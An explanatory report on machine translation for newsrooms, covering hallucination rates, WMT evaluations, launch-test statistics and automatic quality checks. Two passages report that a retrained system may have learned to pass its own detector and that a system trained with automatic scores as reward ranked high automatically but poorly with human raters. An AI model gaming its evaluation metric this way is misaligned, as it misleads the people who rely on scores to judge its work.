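
### How often it happens in news sentences

To estimate a rate, researchers need many sentences not chosen for difficulty. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used ALMA-7B-R, a translation system based on the language model Llama 2, to translate about half a million English news sentences into five languages.

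Software then scored how closely each translation matched its source in meaning, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent), and the researchers counted translations scoring 2.5 or lower as hallucinations. Native speakers checked the flagged Chinese and German translations in a separate sample and found severe errors in 97% of the Chinese ones and 87% of the German ones.

The researchers then retrained the system to hallucinate less and repeated the test:

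| English into | Hallucinations before retraining | Share that were loops | Hallucinations after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| German | 39 | 77% | 1 |
| Czech | 179 | 75% | 4 |
| Russian | 196 | 61% | 0 |
| Icelandic | 388 | 58% | 35 |
| Chinese | 2,192 | 86% | 80 |

Before retraining, the average hallucination rate was 0.127%, or about one sentence in 800. Chinese accounted for nearly three-quarters of the cases, and the average for the other four languages was about 0.04%. NLLB-3.3B, an older type of system built only for translation, hallucinated in 1.74% of sentences.

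Tang and colleagues put the share of hallucinations that were loops at 60% to 80%. They counted a translation as a loop if its most repeated four-word sequence occurred considerably more often than the most repeated one in the source. The high share of loops is fairly reassuring for an editor, because nobody would knowingly publish one. The remaining hallucinations came to about 600 in 2.4 million translations, or one in 4,000. At that rate, an exchange that translated 53 stories of 25 sentences each into one language every day would get about one such hallucination every three days.

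But the detector was designed to find translations that differed drastically from their source. An added country or a missing denial leaves most of a sentence's meaning intact, so it would probably pass. The rate also depends heavily on the cutoff, rising from 0.127% to 1.07% when the researchers counted every score up to 3 instead of 2.5, although many of the extra cases may have been ordinary mistranslations. The lower figure is best understood as the rate of drastic failures for one fairly small model, which newer systems have since overtaken.

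Quotation marks, web addresses and words in capitals made hallucinations more likely, but not in every language. Quotation marks had a statistically significant effect for Chinese, Czech and Russian, but not for German or Icelandic. Different sentences also failed in different languages. Of the 2,178 English sentences in a second sample that caused hallucinations in Chinese, no more than 17 did so in any one of the other languages. So a story that translates well into Czech may still fail in Russian.

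### Training a system to hallucinate less

Tang and colleagues retrained the system using its own mistakes. They had it translate another 27 million English sentences and collected the hallucinations. For each one, they generated 40 alternative translations and chose the one closest in meaning to the source. If the detector accepted that translation, they paired it with the hallucination. This gave them about 16,600 pairs without any human annotation.

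They then trained the system to prefer the good translation in each pair. Apart from a weighting for pairs with a bigger difference in quality, the penalty for a source text x was:

penalty = −ln σ(β × ln [P(good | x) / P(bad | x)]) − ln P(good | x)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. The first part of the penalty falls as the good translation becomes more probable relative to the bad one. The second part, which is the same as in ordinary training, falls as the good translation becomes more probable, regardless of the bad one.

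Using both parts together cut the hallucination rate by 96%, from 0.127% to 0.005%, and both were necessary. With only the second part, the rate fell to 0.078%. With only the first, it rose to 3.56%, almost entirely because the system produced 83,836 hallucinations in Russian. The rate probably rose because a system can reduce the first part by making both translations less probable, as long as the bad one falls further. Nothing then stops it from producing a third translation that is worse than either.

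Training on these pairs alone lowered the system's general quality score from 81.8 to 80.8. Adding pairs that reflected general translation quality raised it to 81.6 and kept the hallucination rate at 0.005%. The average hallucination rate also fell from 0.273% to 0.030% for French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the retraining data.

The same detector selected the training pairs and measured the result, so the system may partly have learned to pass the detector. This is less of a worry for loops, because a separate check for repetition also showed an improvement. The gain was smaller for milder errors, with the rate falling by 75% instead of 96% when the cutoff was 3.

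The researchers also did not measure omissions separately. One way to reduce omissions is to match words in the source to words in the translation and train the system to leave fewer unmatched. *M²PO* (2025), which discusses training against both hallucination and omission, warns that this method often lowers general translation quality. That makes sense, because good translators regularly merge, split and omit words.

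A broadcaster that buys translation from a commercial service can't retrain the system this way, but it can ask whether the supplier has trained the system to avoid hallucination and omission, and how the supplier measured the effect.

### Why one benchmark reports rates above 33%

Wu and colleagues report far higher rates. They tested 17 language models on translation from English into 11 languages. Hallucination rates ranged from 33.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to about 58%, with one outlier, ByteDance's Seed-X-PPO-7B, at 84%. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that even a good model invents something in about one sentence in three.

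They mean something different because of how the researchers chose the sentences. They started with 4.07 million English sentences from two large collections and had four commercial models translate all of them, which produced about 16 million translations. Three other models checked each translation, and five professional linguists reviewed those that at least two of the models flagged as hallucinations. The linguists confirmed 5,435 cases, whose source sentences became the test.

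Every sentence in the test had therefore already made at least one strong model hallucinate. The 5,435 confirmed cases amount to about one in 3,000 of the original translations and came from at most one in 750 of the original sentences. A model that hallucinated on a third of those one in 750 sentences and on no others would have an overall rate of about one in 2,250, or 0.04%. The true rate would be higher, since each model presumably also fails on some sentences that the first four handled well, but it would still be far below 33%.

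In the original, unselected text, the researchers found the highest rate, about 0.24%, in texts of fewer than 50 characters. The rate was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose again in longer texts. Many headlines and captions have fewer than 50 characters, so editors should check them separately even when the article itself is sound.

Even the benchmark's ranking of models should be read with some caution. Language models did the final scoring, and the researchers report that these judges agreed with the linguists in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of hallucination. But the researchers measured agreement only on the 5,435 confirmed hallucinations, which the same kind of automatic judging had first picked out, so the figures don't show how often the judges wrongly flag a good translation. The benchmark also has no category for omissions, so a model could score well while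 regularly leaving things out.

### Languages with less data

Research is divided on whether hallucination is more common in languages with less training data, partly because some of the best-known studies test question answering and not translation. One would expect it to be, since the system has learned less about how words in those languages correspond to words in others.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested six families of language models on questions in 30 languages. After adjusting for answer length, it found no apparent link between the rate of hallucination in a language and the amount of online text in that language. Smaller models hallucinated more, and so did models that supported more languages.

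In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) tested five models on questions about Wikipedia articles. Depending on the model, between 18% and 60% of the answers in Icelandic contained at least one hallucination, compared with 1% to 7% in English. Every model also hallucinated more often in Danish than in German. Thoresen and Smart warn that the software they used to detect hallucinations may raise more false alarms in languages with less data.

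Thoresen and Smart's test is closer to translation, because the models were given a text and were supposed to stick to it. In the other study, the models had to rely largely on what they had learned in training. Neither result can be applied directly to news translation, because a translator only needs to understand the source and express it in another language, not to know the answers to questions.

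Studies of translation itself suggest that the risk of hallucination is greatest in languages with very little data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that hallucinations were common in translations from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. The pattern is much less clear among languages with more data. In Tang and colleagues' test, Icelandic had ten times as many hallucinations as German, as one would expect, but Chinese had more than five times as many as Icelandic.

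Wu and colleagues got a very different result for Chinese. The linguists confirmed only 51 hallucinations in Chinese, the fewest of the 11 languages, and 1,025 in Portuguese, although all 11 have plenty of training text. The two teams used different models and definitions, and many of the Portuguese cases were probably translations into Spanish. A language's risk evidently depends on the system as well as on the amount of training data, so a broadcaster can't infer it from a published ranking of languages.

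*HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) may now allow a more consistent comparison. Professional translators marked the hallucinated passages in its 350,959 translations, which cover 38 language pairs with roughly 8,000 to 10,000 translations per pair.

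## Testing a language before launch

A translation system can be good enough for one language and useless for another. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Brown and colleagues, 2026) mentions emergency managers who judged tools such as Google Translate for all languages by testing only one, because they had a native speaker of it in the office. Published evaluations show how badly this can go wrong, and they can help a broadcaster shortlist systems, but only a test on the broadcaster's own stories can show whether a language is ready.

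### The 2025 and 2026 conference evaluations

In 2025, 60 systems took part in the yearly evaluation run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). For each of 16 language pairs, the organisers used automatic scores to pick about 18 systems, then had bilingual annotators judge their output along with a professional translation, if there was one. To make the most of the budget, annotators saw only the half of the texts on which the systems differed most. They used ESA, with its scale from 0 to 100, for 14 pairs. Kocmi and colleagues report these averages for 12 of them:

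| Language pair | Best machine translation | Claude 4 | Human translation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
| English to Serbian | 94.2 | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 88.8 | 82.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 90.3 | 85.6 | 87.3 |
| English to Czech | 88.7 | 79.6 | 84.5 |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 75.9 | 70.5 |
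| English to Italian | 79.4 | 72.1 | none |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 53.0 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 47.8 | 87.5 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 55.7 | 78.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best machine score in every row except Egyptian Arabic, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did better. In Italian, Gemini tied with another system. Across all 16 pairs, Gemini was in the top group 14 times and matched or beat the human translation in ten of those. Fifteen pairs had a human translation, which reached the top group in only six.

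The best and worst pairs are 85 points apart, but different people judged each language, and some were probably stricter than others. Comparing a machine with the human translation in the same row is safer, because the same annotators judged both. The best system scored eight points higher than the human translator in German, four lower in Estonian and ten lower in Icelandic. The choice of system also matters much more in some languages than in others. Anthropic's Claude 4 was two points behind the best system for Czech to German and 30 points behind for English to Icelandic.

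The Maasai result is hard to interpret. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine translations largely unusable, and systems often produced Swahili instead. But the professional human translation scored just as badly and the annotators rarely agreed with each other, so that translation or the scoring may also have been flawed. Bhojpuri shows that a system can do well even in a language with little data. Bhojpuri is close to Hindi, which has plenty, and the best system did very well, though another that people judged scored 1.7.

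Broadcasters that translate video should look at the results for speech, where systems worked from a recording or an automatic transcript with errors. For Italian, the best system scored 86.1 on news articles and 71.9 on speech.

The organisers began selecting difficult texts in 2025 because systems had improved, so that year's scores can't be compared directly with those from 2024. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper by the AI company Cohere about its own translation model, describes an expanded version of the 2024 test as mostly solved and much easier than the 2026 one.

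For 2026, WMT (2026) planned for people to judge every system except obviously broken ones. It also added languages with much less text, including Northern Sámi and two minority languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian. Annotators used a new version of ESA, which Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested in *Contrastive ESA* on 12 systems translating English into Japanese. The annotator sees several translations of a document together, marks the errors in each, then scores each. This took less time than judging translations separately and gave more consistent scores, so it would also suit a broadcaster choosing between suppliers.

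The 2026 data contain 102,060 assessments of 48 systems in 23 language pairs (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, *In the Blind*, 2026). Annotators marked 561,481 errors and rated 49.1% of them major. These totals combine all the languages, so they don't show how much the results differ between languages.

Neither year's human evaluation included Polish, Hungarian or Romanian, the languages of the BBC's pilots. The 2025 test included Romanian, but only software scored the translations. Most of the language pairs also started from English, so the results are little help to a Portuguese newsroom that wants to run Finnish stories.

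### Crisis information in 36 languages

Bansal and colleagues tested a wider range of languages. They took 2,100 sentences about Covid-19 from a collection that aid organisations had helped create. The collection included human translations into languages whose speakers might be hit hardest by a future pandemic. They ran the sentences through seven systems: Google's and Microsoft's translation services, three OpenAI models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The test covered translation both from and into English for 36 languages and varieties.

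With so many languages to test, the researchers relied on two automatic scores that compare a machine translation with a human one. BLEU counts the words and sequences of two to four words that the translations share. chrF++ mostly counts shared sequences of characters, which is fairer to languages whose words change form a lot. The researchers called a system "usable" for a language if it reached 30 out of 100 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++, and "borderline" if it reached only one of these thresholds.

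The best BLEU score for translation from English was 55 for Indonesian, 29 for Hausa, 25 for Pashto, 18 for Somali, 13 for Amharic and 9 for Oromo. Part of this gap comes from the measure, because BLEU gives lower scores to languages such as Amharic, which can express in one word what takes several in English. But scores for the same language also differed greatly between systems. Microsoft scored 44 for Lingala, spoken in the two Congos, while the other six systems scored between 9 and 16.

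To check the thresholds, four people rated translations into English by Microsoft and Gemini from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning usable in a crisis. They did not know the source languages, so they compared each translation with the original English. Hindi scored above 4.5 with both systems. Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, scored 1.8 with Gemini, and Microsoft did not support it. The ratings closely followed the automatic scores and suggested thresholds of about 23 for BLEU and 45 for chrF++. This agreement is encouraging, but it is based on only seven system-language pairs, all into English.

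The Lingala result is more worrying for an editor. Both systems averaged nearly 3.6, well above the threshold, yet the raters gave 7.1% of each system's sentences a 1, the rating for incomprehensible or dangerously misleading text. If such errors occurred at random, a 25-sentence story would contain 1.8 of them on average, and only about one story in six would have none.

Some of the errors were harmful. Gemini translated a Dinka sentence about antiseptic soap as a statement that certain people "should be killed immediately". It translated a neutral remark in Nigerian Fulfulde about measuring mortality as "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll". It also changed a Kanuri sentence about Turkey seizing ventilators destined for Spain into one about Turkey sending them there. An editor might catch the first error without seeing the source, but probably not the other two.

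Borderline systems also made such errors. Gemini translated a Lingala statement that Pakistan would not evacuate its citizens from China as one about Pakistan launching a person into space with China. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, translating from Oromo, changed a study of pigs, ducks and chickens into one of sheep, donkeys and chickens.

Sometimes the models produced no translation. Gemini returned nothing for 79% of sentences into Kanuri, and OpenAI's content filters blocked more than a quarter of the sentences from Lingala, often for supposed hate speech. Missing translations would be a nuisance for a newsroom, but at least editors would notice them.

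### Why some languages do worse

The most obvious cause is a shortage of text. A system trained on thousands of translations of a legal term will usually get it right, while one trained on only two may get it wrong. Extra work on a particular language can partly make up for the shortage. In the 2025 WMT evaluation, Erlendur, a system built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 68.3 for Icelandic, while the newer Claude 4 scored 47.8 without such help.

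A shortage of translated text also leads some services to translate through English. Few people have translated Finnish news into Portuguese, so the software may translate the Finnish into English and then the English into Portuguese. If each step introduces a critical error into 1% of stories, and the errors are independent, about 2% of stories will contain at least one (1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02). English can also lose information that both of the other languages express. The Spanish *su abogada* is a female lawyer, but after passing through English as "lawyer" she may become *o advogado*, a male lawyer, in Portuguese. A broadcaster should therefore test the whole route, even if each step scores well separately.

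Systems also tend to translate into English better than into Hausa, because they are trained on far more English than anything else. In Bansal and colleagues' 2025 tests, Google's BLEU score was 39.7 from Hausa into English and 27.4 from English into Hausa. Some of this difference again comes from the measure, but scores are higher into English for nearly every language with little data. This is a problem for international broadcasters, because most of their new services would translate out of English. A newsroom that has used machine translation for years to follow Hausa media has learned little about whether it can use it to publish in Hausa.

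A system can also fail by writing a good sentence in the wrong variety of a language or the wrong script. Many systems in the WMT evaluation produced Modern Standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian Arabic, and seven scored below 3.5. That would be a serious fault in soap opera subtitles, but Arabic news is normally written in the standard language, so those scores need not deter a broadcaster.

Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and two commercial services wrote almost entirely in Cyrillic when the task called for Latin. Software can fix that easily because each Cyrillic letter has a fixed Latin equivalent. Converting Latin to Cyrillic is harder, since pairs of Latin letters such as *nj* sometimes stand for one Cyrillic letter and sometimes for two. A more serious error occurred in Kurdish, where GPT-5.4 and Gemini produced Sorani when asked for Kurmanji. Sorani has a different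 script, and many Kurmanji speakers would struggle to read it.

### Why automatic scores fail where they are most needed

Software that scores translations has the same problem as the translation system, which limits its use to a broadcaster with no Somali speakers. Modern scoring programs are trained on texts in many languages and on human ratings of translations, and both are scarce for the languages in which translation is worst. In 2025, WMT's organisers did not trust their usual measures for Bhojpuri and Maasai and used only chrF++, which requires human translations for comparison.

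In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe facing this shortage while building a scoring program for the 2026 conference. They needed examples of good and bad translations into Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, so they took 2,000 existing segments, treated half as perfect, and damaged the rest by deleting words, inserting random ones or changing the punctuation. They acknowledge that this is not as good as real data. A program that can detect a random word may still miss a fluent sentence that names the wrong country.

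Even a good human translation to compare with does not solve the problem. Suppose the human version of a sentence is "The court has not authorised the businessman's extradition" and a system leaves out "not". Ignoring punctuation and capitals, all seven of the system's words appear in the human version, as do five of its six two-word sequences, three of its five three-word sequences and one of its four four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these fractions, takes the fourth root and applies a penalty for being one word short:

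BLEU = e^(1 − 8/7) × (7/7 × 5/6 × 3/5 × 1/4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.52

The false sentence scores 52 out of 100, well above the threshold of 30. "Judges have not approved extraditing the businessman" is faithful but scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the human version. Researchers normally use BLEU on thousands of sentences, where such accidents partly even out, but the average can't show how many stories reverse a fact.

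Newer measures are designed to compare meaning instead of wording, but their results often conflict. In the 2025 evaluation, WMT's organisers used five such measures to rank the systems' translations of each paragraph. In 24% of cases, at least two of the measures placed the same translation 60% or more of the ranking apart. The measures can also be wrong about an entire language. One of the two language models that WMT used as judges scored the human translation into Icelandic 15 points lower than the other did. Human annotators ranked that translation first, and the developers of the model that gave the lower score had not optimised it for Icelandic.

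Developers can also train a system to score well on automatic measures. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that automatic scores might favour systems that use such scores to choose between possible translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which its developers had trained with similar scores as a reward, came first in the automatic ranking for nearly every language pair. Human raters also judged its translations to be good in many languages, but they gave it 63.2 for Icelandic, 14 points behind Gemini, and 3.2 for Egyptian Arabic.

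Automatic scores are still useful for ruling systems out. If a system scores 5 on BLEU in a language, there is little point in paying people to read its output. A high score should only qualify the system for the next stage, in which people read its translations.

### Drawing the sample

The launch test begins with a random sample of the stories the broadcaster would translate. If the service will carry court reports, sport and live updates, the sample needs all three in their usual proportions, including headlines and captions. It should also cover several months, because 300 stories from the week of an election would repeat the same names and phrases and provide much less evidence than 300 varied ones.

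Editors may want to test extra stories about crime or casualties, where errors do the most damage. They should report those results separately, because adding them to the main sample would distort the overall rate.

The stories should be recent, because a model may have seen older ones and their published translations during training. Bansal and colleagues suspected this when several systems scored above 55 on Spanish sentences from public sources but only around 36 on unpublished medical conversations. Conversations may also be harder to translate, but using stories written after the model's release ensures that it didn't see them in training.

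The broadcaster also has to decide whether to test the machine's raw output, the versions editors have corrected, or both. If it wants to know whether it can publish without an editor, reviewers should check the raw output. If editors will correct every story, testing the corrected versions shows what readers will get, and testing the raw output shows how much the editors have to catch.

### Marking critical errors

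Reviewers who read both languages then compare every story with its source. They need a written definition of a critical error, with examples such as a reversed verdict, a wrong death toll or an accusation stated as fact. The test result is the number of stories with at least one such error, regardless of style.

Two people should check each story without seeing each other's marks, because even trained annotators miss conspicuous errors. If each reviewer finds three-quarters of critical errors, two would together find about 94%, provided they don't tend to miss the same ones. A third person can settle disagreements.

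The organiser can measure the reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in some extra stories. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors, they have probably missed some of the real ones too, and the broadcaster should allow for that when it calculates the result.

This work is substantial but feasible. WMT's annotators in 2025 took between 0.3 and 1.5 seconds per source word. At one second per word, each reviewer would need about 33 hours to check 300 stories of 400 words. Finding the reviewers may be harder. Bansal and colleagues expected to struggle to find any for some of their languages. A broadcaster that can't find two people who read both languages and can spare a week will also struggle to investigate complaints after launch, so it has good reason to delay.

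### Setting the limit

Before anyone sees the results, the broadcaster should decide how many critical errors it will accept. Otherwise an editor keen to launch can find a reason to dismiss any error in the sample as unusual.

A clean sample is weaker evidence than it seems. Let p be the true share of stories with a critical error. The chance that n randomly chosen stories contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

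(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a test of 300 stories finds no critical errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A service that publishes 40 stories a day publishes 14,600 a year, so as many as 146 of them could have critical errors. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the service would need to test about 3,000 stories and find no critical errors.

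| Stories tested, all clean | Highest plausible rate | Stories with a critical error per year, at 40 a day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3% | up to 438 |
| 300 | 1% | up to 146 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 44 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 15 |

These figures assume that reviewers find every error. If they find only three-quarters, the highest plausible rate after 300 clean stories rises from 1% to 1.33%, or 195 stories a year. If reviewers miss nothing but find one critical error in 300 stories, the highest plausible rate is about 1.6%, and the broadcaster would have to check about 474 stories in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%.

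The true rate may well be much lower than these limits, and a strict test will fail some good systems. A system with a true rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of producing at least one critical error in 300 stories. Retesting the same system on new samples after a failure makes it easier for a bad system to pass. A system with a true rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. After a failure, the broadcaster should change something, such as the system or its instructions, before testing again, and should keep a record of every attempt.

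The right limit depends on whether anyone checks the translations. If a bilingual editor checks every story against the source, 300 clean stories are a reasonable basis for a launch, since the editor should catch most of the remaining errors. If nobody checks, 146 false stories a year is hard to defend, and the broadcaster needs something closer to the 3,000-story test. That test would take two reviewers about 333 hours each, which few broadcasters will pay for in advance. They can instead launch with full bilingual review and record every critical error reviewers find in the raw translations. At 40 stories a day, they would reach 3,000 stories in 75 days.

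### Repeating the test when the model changes

A test result applies to one version of one system in one language pair. Suppliers of online translation update their models regularly, and an update can make translation worse for some languages. Bansal and colleagues ran the same sentences through Google's and Microsoft's services in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Microsoft's BLEU score from English into Pashto fell from 21.1 to 12.8 between the first two tests and was 13.6 in the third. Its score for Hausa rose from 16.0 to 25.2 and then 28.8. Google's score for French went from 34.1 to 44.6 and back to 34.9. Some of the drops may reflect different wording rather than more errors, but a customer would have to check the translations to know.

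The broadcaster should ask its supplier to keep it on a fixed version of the translation system, or at least to announce changes. It can also check for unannounced changes by sending the same few hundred sentences to the service every week and having software count how many translations differ from the week before. A language model's wording can vary even when nothing has changed, so the broadcaster should first establish how much variation is normal.

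When the model changes, reviewers can save time by retranslating the original 300 stories and checking only the sentences that are different. If the broadcaster has reported the errors it found to the supplier, it needs new stories, because the supplier may have fixed those sentences and little else. The broadcaster also needs to retest each language, because the same update may have improved Microsoft's Hausa and damaged its Pashto.

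## Automatic checks before publication

A broadcaster can run software that checks each translation before publication and flags segments that look wrong. An editor then compares the flagged segments with the source text. These checks help find critical errors in individual stories, whereas a launch test only measures how often the system makes them.

Such a check can fail by missing a critical error or by flagging a sound translation. Because critical errors are rare, false alarms usually far outnumber real ones. Suppose a service translates 1,000 segments a day, or 40 stories of 25 segments, and 10 of the segments contain a critical error. A check catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the other segments:

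- Real alarms: 10 × 0.8 = 8
- False alarms: 990 × 0.1 = 99
- Missed errors: 10 − 8 = 2

The editor gets 107 alarms, of which about one in 13 is real. Checking them at two minutes each takes more than three and a half hours. After many false alarms, the editor may also start to dismiss alarms too quickly.

The percentage of correct decisions is a poor way to judge such a check. The one above is right about 899 segments, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 990. Researchers therefore often use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that does no better than chance:

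MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP counts real alarms, FP false alarms, FN missed errors and TN correctly translated segments that pass. The check in the example scores (8 × 891 − 99 × 2) / √(107 × 10 × 990 × 893), or about 0.23.

### Rules for numbers, dates and names

The simplest checks compare details that translation should not change. A program extracts the numbers from both texts, converts them to a common format and flags any without a match, such as a count of 71 injured people that was translated as 17. Most of the work is in the conversion. The program must convert the Spanish "1,6 billones" to 1,600,000,000,000 and the German *halb acht* to 7:30, or it will flag correct translations and pass wrong ones.

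Rules that compare the numbers and dates in a translation with those in the original miss correct numbers in the wrong place. They would not catch "three killed and 40 injured" translated as "40 killed and three injured", because both contain the same numbers. The rules also raise false alarms when a translation sensibly replaces 12 with "a dozen" or "yesterday" with "on Tuesday".

Names are hard to check because their spelling can change between languages. A rule requiring identical spelling would flag "Kowalska's testimony" as a translation of "Zeznania Kowalskiej", although it is correct. A rule that ignored Polish endings would accept that translation, but it would also accept the mistranslation "Kowalski's testimony".

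WMT26 (2026) also suggests checking the output's language, formatting and length relative to the source. These checks can catch repeated text, translations into the wrong language and long articles that were summarised instead of translated. They are much worse at finding small omissions. If a 400-word story loses the four words "who denies the allegations", its length changes by only 1%.

Rules cost almost nothing to run, but someone has to write and maintain them for each language pair. There is little evidence of how well they work. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a system in which rules determine whether to release a translation, replace it or try again. Its evaluation tested whether each warning led to the right action, not how accurately the rules found errors in ordinary translations. A broadcaster could measure their accuracy by running its rules on the stories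 from its launch test, where reviewers have already marked the critical errors.

### Approved names and terms

A broadcaster can also keep a list of approved translations, such as "formal suspect" for the Portuguese *arguido*. It can give the list to the translation system and then check that each approved term appears wherever its source term does.

*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) tested scoring programs on translations with deliberate errors. The programs easily detected unrelated or scrambled text but could miss wrong tenses and substituted titles. Checking translations against a list of current officials could catch some of these errors, such as a deputy minister being called a minister.

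The list covers only the terms someone has thought to include. According to Machine Translate, the 2026 conference's paper on terminology is subtitled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". Finding them is especially hard in news, where an unfamiliar name can fill the headlines within hours. Some terms also need a person's judgment. Even if the list includes both Polish words for Georgia, someone has to choose the right one for each story.

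### Quality estimation

Quality estimation software scores a translation without comparing it to a human one. One type is a trained scorer such as COMETKiwi, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. It takes little computing power to run, but it gives the editor a score with no explanation.

The other type is a general language model told to score the translation, list its errors or both. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Italian "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" The software should give this a low score, such as 25%, and mark the wrong words.

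In the 2025 evaluation, language models were best at ranking translation systems by overall quality. Simpler programs that compared the translation with a human one did better on individual segments, but a newsroom has no human translation of a new story. The software was much worse than people at marking the exact errors and judging their severity. In tests designed to expose weaknesses, it could give good scores to fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

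Language models did better in 2026. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper by the Chinese company Tencent, reprints these results from that year's evaluation, where 1 is perfect agreement with human annotators:

| Scorer | Uses a human reference | Agreement on segments | Agreement on systems |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
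| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| COMETKiwi22 | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The segment figure is based on pairs of translations, and it is high if the software's scores differ most for the pairs where the annotators' scores differ most. Software with a high figure helps a broadcaster choose between two translations, but the better one may still contain a critical error.

Broadcasters can also run small models on their own computers, which avoids sending unpublished stories to an outside company. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) found that two such models ranked translation systems better than COMETKiwi, but all the small models they tested were weak at judging single segments. The models also reported errors that weren't there. For Czech to German, the researchers discarded half of the errors listed by one small model, Qwen3, because it quoted words that did not appear in the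 translation or listed the same error twice. They discarded 7% of those listed by Google's larger Gemini 3 Flash.

Quality estimation is cheap even with a large model. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to score the entire 2026 test set, which took about 79 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A service that translates 1,000 sentences a day might need about 100,000 tokens a day, which would cost far less than an editor's time.

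A broadcaster can't set a minimum score for Hindi translations and reuse it for Tamil. *XQ-MEval* (2026) found that scoring programs give different scores to equally good translations depending on the language. *IndicQE-APE* (2026) found that a version of COMETKiwi ranked translations within an Indian language better than the other tested models, but of the three trained scorers, its scores were the least comparable across languages.

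Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, found that both types of software also predict more errors as a translation gets longer, even when it contains none. Long paragraphs will therefore raise extra false alarms. Very short texts such as headlines, where Wu and colleagues found the highest hallucination rate, may pass too easily.

### Tests on critical errors

Software with a good general score may still miss a reversed verdict. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested this more directly by asking language models only whether German translations of English sentences contained a major error. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.95 on a collection of artificial errors that people had checked, but 0.33 on a 2021 collection with subtler changes of meaning.

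The other scores that Chopra and colleagues report give an estimate of what GPT-4o's score of 0.33 means in practice. About 28% of the translations in the 2021 collection had a critical error. GPT-4o caught roughly 70% of these and wrongly flagged about a third of the translations without one. The best model on that collection was a version of GPT-4o-mini that the researchers had retrained on about 170,000 labelled translations. It scored 0.51, which corresponds to catching about 70% of the critical errors and wrongly flagging about 17% of the other translations. In the example service with 1,000 segments a day, this model would miss 3 of the 10 errors and raise about 170 false alarms. The check assumed in that example is therefore better than the best one in this test.

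These models are old, and current ones would probably do better. But the difference between 0.95 and 0.33 for the same model is a good reason to ask a supplier whether its accuracy figures come from artificial errors.

Another test, described in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025), gave models a source sentence and two translations, one of which was wrong. The errors fell into eleven categories, including negations, numbers, dates, names, tenses, pronouns and additions. The test had 100 examples in each direction for English-French and English-German.

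The best models averaged about 0.8 on F1, a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The models' error rates varied between categories without a clear pattern, so an editor couldn't, for example, rely on them for negations and check only the numbers by hand. The test was also easier than a newsroom's task, because the models only had to pick which of two translations was wrong.

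A much cheaper program, which judges whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference), scored between 0.73 and 0.88. "It is cold" follows from "it is cold and wet", so Gogoulou and colleagues did not count omissions as errors. A program that checks only whether the translation follows from the source would therefore pass a story that left out the mayor's denial.

### Why omissions escape

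Software that looks for wrong words in a translation has nothing to mark when words are missing. According to Machine Translate, Maksim Silchenko presented an audit at the 2026 conference that tested whether scoring programs treat omissions and additions differently. Silchenko pre-registered the audit, committing to a plan beforehand, which stops a researcher from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

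Other studies suggest that the difference is large. *M²PO* compared two trained scorers with human judgments of hallucinations and omissions. Both scorers' agreement with the human judgments fell by more than 10 points out of 100 when the data included omissions.

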